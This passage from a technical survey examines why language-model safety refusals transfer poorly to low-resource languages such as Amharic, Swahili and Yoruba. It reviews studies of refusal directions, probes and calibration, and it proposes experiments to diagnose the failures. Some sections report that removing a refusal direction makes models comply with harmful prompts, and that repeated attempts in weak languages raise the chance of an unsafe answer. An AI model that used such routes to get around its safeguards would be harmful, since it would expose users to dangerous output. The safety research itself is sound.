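The English-only figures are the relevant ones for refusal because safety training is mostly in English. LangRank and many later systems instead rank the source languages one could train on for a given target language. A distance measure that ranks sources well for Swahili may not predict whether Swahili or Thai will lose more performance when the source is English.

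### Tests on more languages

Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) studied 263 languages and three tasks in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*. For each target language, they correlated the accuracy of models trained on different source languages with the similarity between source and target, then averaged the correlations across targets. Syntactic similarity correlated at 0.57 with parsing accuracy and 0.37 with tagging accuracy. For topic classification using mBERT's hidden states, no similarity measure had a correlation above 0.27.

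They also ran topic classification on the same sentences using counts of character sequences instead of hidden states. With these counts, the best predictor of transfer was the overlap in three-character sequences, at 0.65. Although the languages, texts and labels were the same, the pattern of transfer between languages had only a 0.28 correlation with mBERT's. The distance between two languages is therefore of little use for predicting transfer unless we know how the model encodes them.

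Whether pretraining had included the languages mattered more for mBERT. Its average topic accuracy was 68.3% when pretraining had included both the source and target languages, 46.5% when it had included only the target, 36.1% when it had included only the source, and 33.2% when it had included neither. In *Cross-Prompt Encoder for Low-Performing Languages*, Mikaberidze, Saghinadze and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern on the same benchmark for XLM-R, a larger multilingual model. After training on English, XLM-R averaged 86.2% accuracy in languages from its pretraining data and 54.0% in the rest. Training on Arabic or Chinese instead changed these averages by less than one point, even though the three source languages are very different.

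Refusal may depend on pretraining text in a less simple way than topic classification does. A model that barely understands a language gets a low score in topic classification, but it may also give few harmful answers in that language, as GPT-4's results in Guarani suggested.

*Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) had already questioned the habit of always training on English. Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared that habit with other ways of choosing a source, on ten tasks and two models. They measured how far the chosen source fell short of the best one, as a percentage of the best one's score. Results varied a lot even between two topic classification datasets with the same model:

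| Way of choosing the source | Loss on SIB-200 | Loss on Taxi1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always English | 13.0% | 44.9% |
| Smallest genetic distance | 23.9% | 63.1% |
| Smallest geographic distance | 31.4% | 39.1% |
| Average of six distances | 27.9% | 29.9% |
| Ranker trained on other languages' scores | 24.9% | 10.0% |

Choosing by any single distance lost more performance for low-resource targets than for high-resource ones, by 12.5 to 36.6 percentage points. Much of this gap arises because the loss is measured as a percentage of the best achievable score, which was lower for low-resource targets, while the absolute loss was similar. Averaging the distances reduced the gap to about 15 points, and one of the trained rankers removed it. Ng and colleagues also tested a method that compares a model's hidden states for parallel Bible verses. It was competitive overall but did worse than the distance-based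 methods on low-resource targets.

The trained ranker is the most promising of these, but it needs task scores from many other languages. A comparable predictor for refusal would need measured refusal errors in dozens of languages before it could make predictions for another. It would also have to predict an error rate, which is harder than ranking languages.

### Separating transfer from general ability

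A model's accuracy in a target language can rise because it transfers better or because it has become better at the task in every language. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) found that target accuracy was almost a linear function of source accuracy across 20 models. The fit had an R² above 0.94 on each of three benchmarks: MGSMv2 (school mathematics), MMLU-ProX-Lite (multiple-choice questions that require reasoning) and ECLeKTic (facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language).

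They propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, or HAT. The model answers each question ten times in the source language and ten times in each target language. Let S be the share of correct answers in the source language, and T the share in the target languages. The score is

HAT = 2 · ∫ from 0 to 1 of E[T | S = s] ds

The integral gives every level of source difficulty equal weight, however many questions the model finds easy. Bajpai and colleagues estimate E[T | S = s] with a straight line through the origin, T = m · s. The integral is then m/2, so the score is simply the slope:

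m = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the two shares for question i. A slope of 1 means that the model does as well in the target languages as in the source.

The gap between source and target accuracy is a misleading measure of transfer because it can grow with source accuracy even when the slope is constant. If T = m · S, the gap is (1 − m) · S. At m = 0.8, the gap is 4 points for a model with 20% source accuracy and 18 points for one with 90%, although both transfer equally well. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the gap on MMLU-ProX-Lite grew from 2.7 to 6.4 points while the HAT score improved from 0.58 to 0.77.

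The paper reports three main findings:

- **Transfer in small models is not broken.** Four models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters had scores of about 0.5 to 0.8. Their low target accuracy came largely from low source accuracy.
- **Larger models transfer only slightly better.** On ECLeKTic, target accuracy was 18.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, but both had a HAT score of about 0.82.
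- **Newer models transfer better on reasoning.** The median score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on MGSMv2 and from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. ECLeKTic showed no such trend.

For the last finding, an algorithm chose which of the newer models to group together, which makes it easier to find a difference between old and new models. The result also held when the models were split strictly by release date. However, some newer models' training data may have included the benchmark questions.

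The score does not completely remove the effect of source accuracy. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, in every language. Its transfer is perfect, but the random variation in ten runs adds to Σ sᵢ² and not to Σ sᵢtᵢ, so the slope is about 0.81. At a 90% chance, the slope would be about 0.99. This is an extreme case, because real questions vary in difficulty, but noise could explain some of the apparent difference between weak and strong models.

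Differences in script mattered only for factual recall. On ECLeKTic, the average score was 0.79 when source and target shared a script and 0.62 when they did not. On the other two benchmarks, the difference was at most 0.02. It isn't clear whether refusal is more like recalling a fact or more like reasoning, so we can't infer from these results whether Amharic's script would make refusal transfer less well.

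For refusal, S could be the share of runs in which the model refuses a harmful English prompt, and T the share in Swahili. Many models refuse almost every harmful English prompt, so S would be near 1 throughout and the slope close to the Swahili refusal rate. The adjustment would change little, and computing it would require testing the model on harmful Swahili prompts anyway.

The straight line also doesn't help with an unseen language, because it predicts a new model's accuracy only in languages where other models already have scores. Even those predictions might fail for refusal, because developers train on different safety data. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed most often in English, so a single line probably would not fit.

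### Why languages share representations or stay apart

Correlations across existing languages can't show what causes transfer, because distant languages also tend to have less text and different scripts. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing languages. They trained small models of about 2 million parameters on facts about when and where people were born and died. Each "language" was a set of sentence templates, and by default the two languages shared no words except names, places and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. They tested whether the model could complete the single-language facts in the other language.

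Models recalled facts in the original language with over 99% accuracy, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Source error was close to zero and the right answers were the same in both languages, so the bounds' terms for source error and conditional shift don't explain the failures. Models that failed represented the same fact separately in the two languages, and this separation appeared early in training.

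Two properties of the data affected whether this happened. One was whether language is informative, meaning that it helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Blum and colleagues added the same new facts to the training data in two ways. One version evened out how often each answer occurred in the two languages, and the other exaggerated the difference. Transfer was consistently worse when the difference was exaggerated.

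A text's language is extractable if it is easy to recognise. The researchers made it harder to recognise by replacing a word-level tokenizer with a character-level one, so that the model had to read several tokens to identify the language, and transfer improved. When they made the languages easy to tell apart again by writing one in capitals and the other in lower case, transfer got worse.

These are interventions, so they are better evidence of cause than the correlations above. But the invented languages had no grammar of their own, and the task was only to recall single facts. In four real models, the more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent the model's factual answers were across the two, which is consistent with the account. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85.

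The result suggests that if nearly all the harmful prompts in a safety dataset are in English and all the Swahili examples are harmless, a model could reduce its training loss by treating Swahili as a sign that it should answer. Giving every language the same proportion of harmful prompts would remove that incentive, even if no prompt appeared in more than one language.

Blum and colleagues also define a language unification score. For each fact, they divide the similarity between its representations in the two languages by the similarity among its representations within one language, then average the ratio over facts. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-lingual accuracy. The share of facts that appeared in both languages also predicted accuracy strongly, so part of this correlation may reflect a common cause.

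### What happens when alignment changes

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, started from another correlation, between sentence retrieval accuracy and transfer on slot filling, a task in which the model picks out details such as the time and place in a user's request. Sentence retrieval accuracy is how often a sentence's hidden state is closer to that of its translation than to those of other sentences in the target language. Across 35 languages, it was highest in the middle layers and much lower for low-resource languages.

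They then tried to improve transfer by training the middle layer to bring translations together. For a sentence s and its translation t, the extra loss is

−log [exp(sim(h_s, h_t)) / Σ_v exp(sim(h_s, h_v))]

where h is the average hidden state of a sentence, sim is cosine similarity, and v ranges over the sentences in the batch. The loss is low when s is more similar to its own translation than to the others. Unlike domain-adversarial training, this matches individual sentences rather than whole distributions.

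The table gives slot-filling results for 15 languages with no task training data. The last column covers the five of these that were used in the alignment training.

| Model and training | Retrieval accuracy | F1, 15 languages | F1, 5 aligned languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, task only | 39.4% | 60.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3, task and alignment | 73.2% | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, task only | 20.9% | 53.5 | 41.6 |
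| Qwen 2.5, task and alignment | 20.5% | 55.3 | 46.5 |

Alignment training helped both models, mostly in the aligned languages. Llama gained 1.5 points as its retrieval accuracy nearly doubled, while Qwen gained slightly more with no rise in retrieval accuracy. Retrieval accuracy is averaged over many layers and language pairs, so Qwen's may have risen in the middle layer without changing the average. Even so, a developer couldn't have predicted either gain from the change in average retrieval accuracy.

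Other interventions also weaken the case for treating correlates of transfer as causes. Philippy and colleagues found that transfer was better when fine-tuning had changed the target language's hidden states more, with a correlation of 0.71 in one layer. They then tried to alter how accuracy depended on distance by freezing selected early layers, but the correlations barely changed in three pilot runs. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes on 17 languages and found that accuracy in other languages fell with syntactic distance, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs. But the benefit of steering the model's behaviour was not proportional to distance.

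Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, attribute the gap in real models to greater variance in target-language answers, so separate representations might not be its main cause. If they are right, a user who wants a fact can ask several times and take the most common answer. For refusal, however, variance helps the attacker, who needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of an unsafe answer, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

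### Comparing trained adapters

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, compared models' weights. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model, on 5,000 examples of a task in English, and did the same for each target language. They then mixed the two adapters in different proportions:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_en + α · θ_tgt

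If M is accuracy in the target language, the barrier between the adapters is

B = max over α of [(1 − α) · M(θ_en) + α · M(θ_tgt) − M(θ_α)]

The barrier, B, is the largest amount by which a mixture's accuracy falls below the straight line between the two adapters' accuracies. A barrier of zero isn't enough to show that transfer worked. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 40% with the English adapter to 80% with the target adapter, B would be zero even though the English adapter had done badly. Lee and colleagues therefore also require the English adapter to match the target adapter's accuracy.

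By this standard, English adapters transferred well for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not for mathematics. The mathematics result is based on only four of 27 combinations of model and language, because the target-language adapter did worse than the original model in the others.

For those four, the researchers tried to improve the English adapter without target labels. They trained its early layers on 500 unlabelled sentences in the target language, its middle layers on 500 English mathematics problems, or both:

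| Extra training | Average barrier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 46.8% |
| Early layers, unlabelled target text | 0.086 | 45.6% |
| Middle layers, English problems | 0.084 | 47.8% |
| Both | 0.084 | 45.8% |

The barrier fell in every case, but accuracy rose only with the English problems. With 250 test problems per language, a one-point gain could easily be chance. The extra training needed no target labels, but measuring the barrier did, because it requires a labelled test set and an adapter trained on thousands of labelled examples.

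The barrier is related to the joint optimal error λ*. If a single adapter did well in both languages, λ* would be small for that class of adapters. But the researchers measured accuracy along the path only in the target language, so we don't know how well the mixtures did in English.

### Which predictors correspond to a term in a bound

| Predictor | Relation to the bounds |
|---|---|
| Typological distance, such as syntactic distance | A correlate. It is the same for every model and task, while the divergence depends on the encoding, the prompts and the class H. |
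| Amount of pretraining data | A correlate. More text may give an encoding with a lower λ*, but no theorem above converts an amount of text into an error. |
| Tokenizer efficiency, or how few tokens a text needs | A correlate. It affects the input from which the model builds its encoding. |
| Sentence retrieval accuracy | A correlate. It ranks translations and does not compare distributions or decisions. |
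| Representation distance | An estimate of the divergence if it measures how well classifiers from the relevant class tell the languages apart. Cosine similarity is only a correlate. |

Retrieval accuracy can be perfect even when divergence is at its maximum. In the earlier example, a large fixed vector separates Swahili hidden states from English ones, which maximizes the divergence for linear classifiers. But if that vector is perpendicular to all differences between sentences, each sentence's translation is still the nearest candidate.

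None of the five predictors measures λ*. This omission matters more for refusal than for topic classification because two languages with similar grammar can be spoken in societies with very different standards of harm.

### From a correlation to a guarantee

An upper bound limits the error in a particular language when its assumptions hold, whereas a correlation describes a tendency across languages, and individual languages can be far from the trend. With a correlation of −0.66, the errors of a linear prediction have a standard deviation 75% as large as that of the quantity being predicted. If accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions would typically miss by 7 or 8 points, and sometimes by 15 or more.

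The correlation is also uncertain. With 14 target languages, the usual 95% confidence interval around Philippy and colleagues' −0.74 runs from about −0.91 to −0.34. Studying every pair of languages gives more data points, but the pairs share languages, so they add much less information than the same number of independent observations would. The 272 pairs in *The Score Is Not the Structure* come from 17 languages, and the probes for four of those performed at or below chance even in their own language.

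Languages with test sets are not a random sample either. Blaschke and colleagues covered 263 of roughly 7,000 languages and note that high-resource languages are over-represented. A trend fitted to these languages has to be extrapolated to the languages with the least text, where refusal is most in doubt.

Testing randomly chosen languages would give a developer a modest guarantee about untested ones, without any theory of language distance. If the developer measured refusal error in 30 randomly chosen languages and there were no ties, the chance that another randomly chosen language would be worse than all 30 is 1 in 31, or about 3%. But 3% of 7,000 languages is more than 200, and an attacker does not have to choose at random.

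## What hidden states show about missed refusals

Measuring refusal in many languages shows where a model fails but not why. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its hidden states on the harmful prompts it answers. They disagree about whether these show a calibration failure or a representation failure. In a calibration failure, harmful Swahili prompts still get higher harmfulness scores than harmless ones, but many score below the model's refusal threshold. A developer could fix this by using a few labelled Swahili prompts to adjust the threshold. In a representation failure, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap so much that no threshold works.

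### Harmfulness and refusal directions

To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the hidden state at one layer and one token, usually the last. They average the hidden states within each set and subtract:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt with hidden state h is then h · v.

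A high score for harmful prompts doesn't prove that the model uses the score. The harmful prompts in a dataset might just be longer, or more often phrased as commands. Researchers therefore change the hidden state while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes:

- **Removal** replaces h with h − (h · v)v, which sets the score to zero.
- **Addition** replaces h with h + c · v, which raises the score by c.

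If removing v makes a model answer requests it used to refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse requests it used to answer, then refusal depends on something along v. This could be harmfulness or the decision to refuse, because a well-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts that went into the average. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models have a direction for each, and that harmfulness can be read at the last token of the request and refusal at the tokens that follow it.

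A refusal direction found in one language often affects refusal in others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Removing the English direction made open models comply with many more harmful prompts in every language. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B's compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Removing directions found with German, Chinese and Thai prompts had similar effects.

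Wang and colleagues point to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English as a reason models fail in some languages, but the separation they measure doesn't explain which languages fail. They use the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba, and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Yet the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with at most 12% in the other four languages. Qwen2.5-7B also had a higher score in Yoruba than in German, Thai and Chinese.

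The English direction also has less effect in some languages with very little text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful prompts from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but left it at 41% in Bashkir (down from 88%) and 43% in Tajik (down from 92%).

Refusal directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts worked poorly in English. Removing them left English compliance at 6% and 33%, respectively, compared with 93% for the Belarusian direction. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' procedure discards harmful prompts that the model isn't inclined to refuse, which would leave few Tajik prompts to average.

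Adding a direction to the hidden states of every prompt can make a model refuse harmless requests too. These experiments are evidence about how refusal works, but a usable repair also needs a way to select which prompts to change.

### Evidence for a calibration failure

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends Wang and colleagues' dataset to 23 languages and tests Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused about 10% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

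The researchers computed one direction from ten high-resource languages combined. Removing it at a middle layer reduced the refusal rate for harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. They then used the same direction to score prompts in the remaining languages.

They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and the measure doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the models rarely refused. But in low-resource languages, harmful prompts scored lower on average, and Qwen needed a larger addition along the direction before its refusal rate peaked.

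High AUROC and low refusal can occur together. The two-Gaussian example used for the upper bounds has almost exactly these refusal rates, 88% and 44%, but its AUROC falls only from 0.99 to 0.90.

To use the remaining signal, Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that decides when to intervene:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and project hidden states onto the space that these directions span.
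2. Train a logistic regression on the projected hidden states, using high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and set its threshold.
3. When the model receives a new prompt, add the combined direction if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and remove it otherwise.

They report refusal selectivity, which is the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. These are the averages over six low-resource languages:

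| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 32 target examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Llama got worse without target-language examples and much better with them, as one would expect if the direction transfers but the threshold doesn't. With the same data, the better of two existing steering methods averaged 33.6, no better than the unmodified models.

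The English rule has the wrong threshold for the target language, and a few labels can correct it. The bound's λ* may still be small for linear classifiers on the full hidden state, because they can detect the language and adjust their threshold.

However, a new threshold only partly fixes the problem if harmful scores fall and harmless ones don't. In the two-Gaussian example, the best new threshold reduces target error from 29% to 18%, compared with 6% for the best threshold in the source language. The improvement is also partial in the real results, where an average selectivity of 54.5 closes about two fifths of the gap to high-resource languages, which score about 87.

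Aziz and colleagues checked why the models still answered some harmful prompts after the intervention. In Gemma, 94% of these failures occurred because the classifier had labelled the prompt harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had labelled the prompt harmful and the method had added the direction. Llama's failures were split about equally between these two types.

In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier recognised 84% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52% of all harmful prompts after the direction was added. Neither moving the threshold nor improving the separation would fix those failures, so we can learn little about Qwen's refusals in Amharic from a bound for thresholds on the harmfulness score.

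Some of these failures may not be harmful answers, because GPT-4o-mini, which judged the responses, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 600 responses, and when it was wrong, it usually counted an answer as a refusal.

The larger limitation is the choice of harmless prompts. They came from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful prompts in topic and wording. The method did raise Gemma's refusal of harmful prompts from 15% to 89% on IndoSafety, a benchmark with locally written Indonesian content. But the researchers again used harmless prompts from their original dataset to measure separation there.

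### Evidence for a representation failure

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that easy harmless prompts make the separation between harmful and harmless prompts look better than it is. They trained logistic regression probes on English hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, then tested them in nine other languages. Each test had 450 prompts, 200 labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless.

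In the easy condition, harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy prompts and 0.534 on the hard ones, so length was a shortcut in the easy condition.

With easy prompts, AUROC on Qwen was at least 0.977 in every language. The table shows how much it fell with hard prompts:

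| Languages | Average drop, Qwen | Average drop, Aya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| High-resource: French, Spanish, Mandarin | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Medium-resource: Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Low-resource: Swahili, Telugu, Amharic | 0.276 | 0.251 |

On Qwen, AUROC fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic was 0.496 to 0.601, which includes chance.

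A new threshold can't fix a failure this large. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with the same variance, an AUROC of 0.561 means that even the best threshold would misclassify about 46% of an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts. At an AUROC of 0.977, it would misclassify about 8%. For thresholds on this probe's score, λ* would therefore be at least about 0.46 in Amharic.

Balani and Panda tested only probes trained on English. A probe trained on Amharic might separate the same prompts along another direction, so this experiment can't show that λ* is large for every linear classifier or, as they claim, that the harmfulness representation itself degrades.

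### Problems with the hard-negative comparison

Balani and Panda describe the change as replacing the harmless prompts, but the harmful prompts also changed, from AdvBench to XSTest. This matters because XSTest's harmless prompts aren't necessarily hard to tell from AdvBench's harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested that combination in English with probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, and AUROC was at least 0.996 in all five models. A cleaner experiment would pair each set of harmful prompts with each set of harmless prompts and report all four results.

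The layer also differed between conditions, because Balani and Panda used the one where the English probe did best in each. For Qwen, it was layer 13 with easy prompts and layer 23 with hard ones. For Aya, it was layer 3 and layer 20. Lopo and colleagues found that the hidden states of translations were much less similar in the last layer of a small Qwen model than in the middle, so part of the drop may come from reading a later, more language-specific layer. Reporting both conditions at both layers would show how much.

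The paper also misdescribes XSTest. It calls the 200 prompts in the harmful group "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, which are small edits of the safe prompts. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Balani and Panda's group sizes match XSTest's, so they probably used the right labels and described them wrongly. If both groups had been safe, it would be hard to explain how an English probe reached an AUROC of 0.997.

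The probe learned from all the English prompts and was then tested on translations of them, which is another weakness. With 3,584 numbers per hidden state and only 450 examples, it could have partly memorised the prompts, which would help most in languages whose hidden states resemble English ones. The probe scored 0.997 on English in cross-validation, where it was tested on prompts it had not seen, so the effect on French or Spanish is probably small. Scores for Hindi or Telugu might be lower on new prompts.

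### Translation and tokenization

Poor translation could also make harmful and harmless prompts hard to separate. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small open model, translated them back, and used chrF to measure how closely the characters matched the English originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The partial correlation between resource tier and the AUROC drop, controlling for chrF, was 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya.

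This control is weaker than it looks for XSTest. A pair of prompts may differ by only one or two words, so one mistranslated word can change whether a prompt should be refused while barely affecting chrF. XSTest includes many puns and figures of speech by design, and these are especially easy to mistranslate. Native speakers would need to confirm that each translated prompt's label is still correct.

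Tokenization is another possible cause. Qwen's tokenizer uses about 8 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, and about 5 in Amharic. Languages that needed more tokens tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. After Balani and Panda controlled for token counts and chrF, the relation between tier and drop was no longer statistically significant on either model. Token counts weren't significant either after controlling for tier and chrF.

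Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations. Hindi is a useful exception because its AUROC fell by only 0.069, even though Qwen uses slightly more tokens for it than for Amharic.

### How much of the English signal remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* uses a different measure in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, the study subtracts the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts, without scaling the result to length 1. Let r_en be this difference in English and r_t the difference in the target language. The retained component is

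100 × (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en)

It is 100% if harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English, and 0% if they have the same average score. These are the values at layer 16 for literal translations:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
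| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili on Llama retained more than 10%. Adapting the prompts to local culture changed the figures by at most about 3 percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural content was not the main reason they were low.

Half of the values are negative, so in those cases harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. This is hard to reconcile with Balani and Panda's easy condition, where an English probe on the same Qwen model reached 0.977 in Amharic and 0.991 in Swahili.

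The choice of harmless prompts may explain much of the conflict. In the African study, the harmless prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset in English, a collection of parallel sentences in Twi, and versions of the Aya instruction dataset in the other three languages. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi therefore includes the difference between a question to a chatbot and an ordinary sentence. A model that represents harmfulness identically in English and Twi could still have a low retained component in this test.

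The retained component also doesn't determine AUROC by itself, because AUROC depends on how widely the scores vary within each class. If the average difference and the spread both shrink to a tenth of their English values, the retained component is 10% but AUROC doesn't change. If the spread stays the same, AUROC falls. Starting from the separation in the two-Gaussian example, it would be 0.73 with 27% retained and 0.58 with 9% retained.

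The study tested English probes on the African languages, but it reports the probes' confidence that harmful prompts were unsafe rather than AUROC. High confidence could mean that the probe labels every Swahili prompt unsafe, including harmless ones. The study also did not add or remove directions in the hidden states, and it describes its evidence as correlational.

### What the three studies have in common

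All three studies include Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic and Swahili, so the disagreement isn't just about different models or languages. They ask different questions:

| Study | What it measures | Harmless prompts | Result in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Ranking of prompts along a direction from ten high-resource languages | Translated Alpaca instructions | AUROC mostly above 0.85, but lower harmful scores |
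| Balani and Panda | Ranking of prompts by an English probe | Translated XSTest prompts in the hard condition | AUROC from 0.56 to 0.79 on Qwen |
| *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | Average difference along the English direction | A different source in English and Twi from the other languages | Under 10% retained in 11 of 12 cases |

The studies agree that a rule learned in English becomes less reliable in low-resource languages and that nobody should assume its threshold still works. The rankings in the first two studies are also compatible, because a model may encode enough to distinguish a request for malware from a request for a recipe, but too little to distinguish killing a person from killing a Python process. Recalibration would then help much more with obvious requests than with difficult ones.

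None of the three trained a classifier on hard pairs in the target language, which is the most direct way to find out whether the information is missing. Ifebi and colleagues came closest. They took 385 harmful prompts, had GPT-5.4 write a harmless counterpart to each with the same structure and length, and translated both sets into 17 other languages. They then trained and tested separate probes in each language.

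AUROC was at least 0.85 in Swahili and all the higher-resource languages, even though Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROC approached chance in late layers. This suggests a calibration failure in Swahili and a representation failure in Yoruba and Zulu, at least in those layers.

But these pairs are easier than XSTest's. One turns a letter that incites violence into a letter that encourages peace, so a probe can succeed by recognising violent words. This makes the high score in Swahili weaker evidence than it seems and the near-chance performance in Yoruba more worrying, though bad machine translation could still explain the Yoruba result.

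### An experiment to distinguish the explanations

Schwarz's English experiments provide a good template. Schwarz wrote 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topics with the help of language models, and reviewed them by hand. Probes trained on easy prompts had AUROCs between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. (Balani and Panda quote a lower range, 0.590 to 0.690, which doesn't match the revised paper.)

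The useful part is what happened as the probes gained access to labels from the difficult pairs. Error here is the average of the miss rate and the over-refusal rate:

| What changed | Error on difficult English pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing: old direction, old threshold | 37% to 50% |
| New threshold for the old direction | 23% to 33% |
| New classifier trained on the difficult pairs | 4% to 11% |

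Schwarz tested the new classifiers on three of the five models, excluding both members of a pair from training when testing on either. The hidden states contained the distinction, but the direction learned from easy prompts captured it poorly. This is neither a simple calibration failure nor a representation failure, and the same could be true in Amharic.

To find out, researchers could write difficult pairs in English and Amharic, have native speakers check the labels, and test at the same layers in both languages. Pairs used for testing should not appear in training in either language. The results would distinguish three cases:

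| English direction with a new threshold | New classifier trained on Amharic | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Low error | Calibration failure |
| High error | Low error | Amharic uses a different direction |
| High error | High error | Representation failure for that type of classifier and layer |

Training another classifier on both languages and adding its English and Amharic errors on new prompts would give an upper estimate of λ*. A low sum would show that one rule can work in both languages, even if the English direction alone can't.

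The experiment also needs a classifier trained only on the words of the prompt. In English, Schwarz's word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.955 after training on the difficult pairs, so even careful matching leaves clues in the vocabulary. In Amharic, comparing a word-based classifier with one trained on hidden states would help locate the failure. If only the word-based classifier could separate the pairs, the model would have lost information that was in the prompt. If both failed, the pairs might be too subtle for either classifier, or the translations might have lost the distinction.

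Finally, the researchers should add the harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states for prompts that the new classifier labels harmful. They should then count how many of the harmful prompts the model refuses, and how many harmless prompts it refuses because the classifier mislabeled them. Qwen's failures in Amharic show why good classification isn't enough. If the model still answers harmful prompts with the direction added, the developer has to change how the model acts on harmfulness as well as how it detects it.

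## Training experiments that change refusal in unseen languages

When a model fails to recognise harm in Swahili, or recognises it and answers anyway, a developer can try further training. Training experiments test the bounds more directly than measurements on a finished model, because each one changes something that corresponds to a term in the bounds. Adding Swahili refusals to the training data makes Swahili part of the source domain. Changing how the model encodes Swahili alters the divergence and λ*, and mistakes in the training labels add to source error. Only languages left out of the training data can show transfer, but papers often average their results with those from languages the training covered.

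### English training and toxic text

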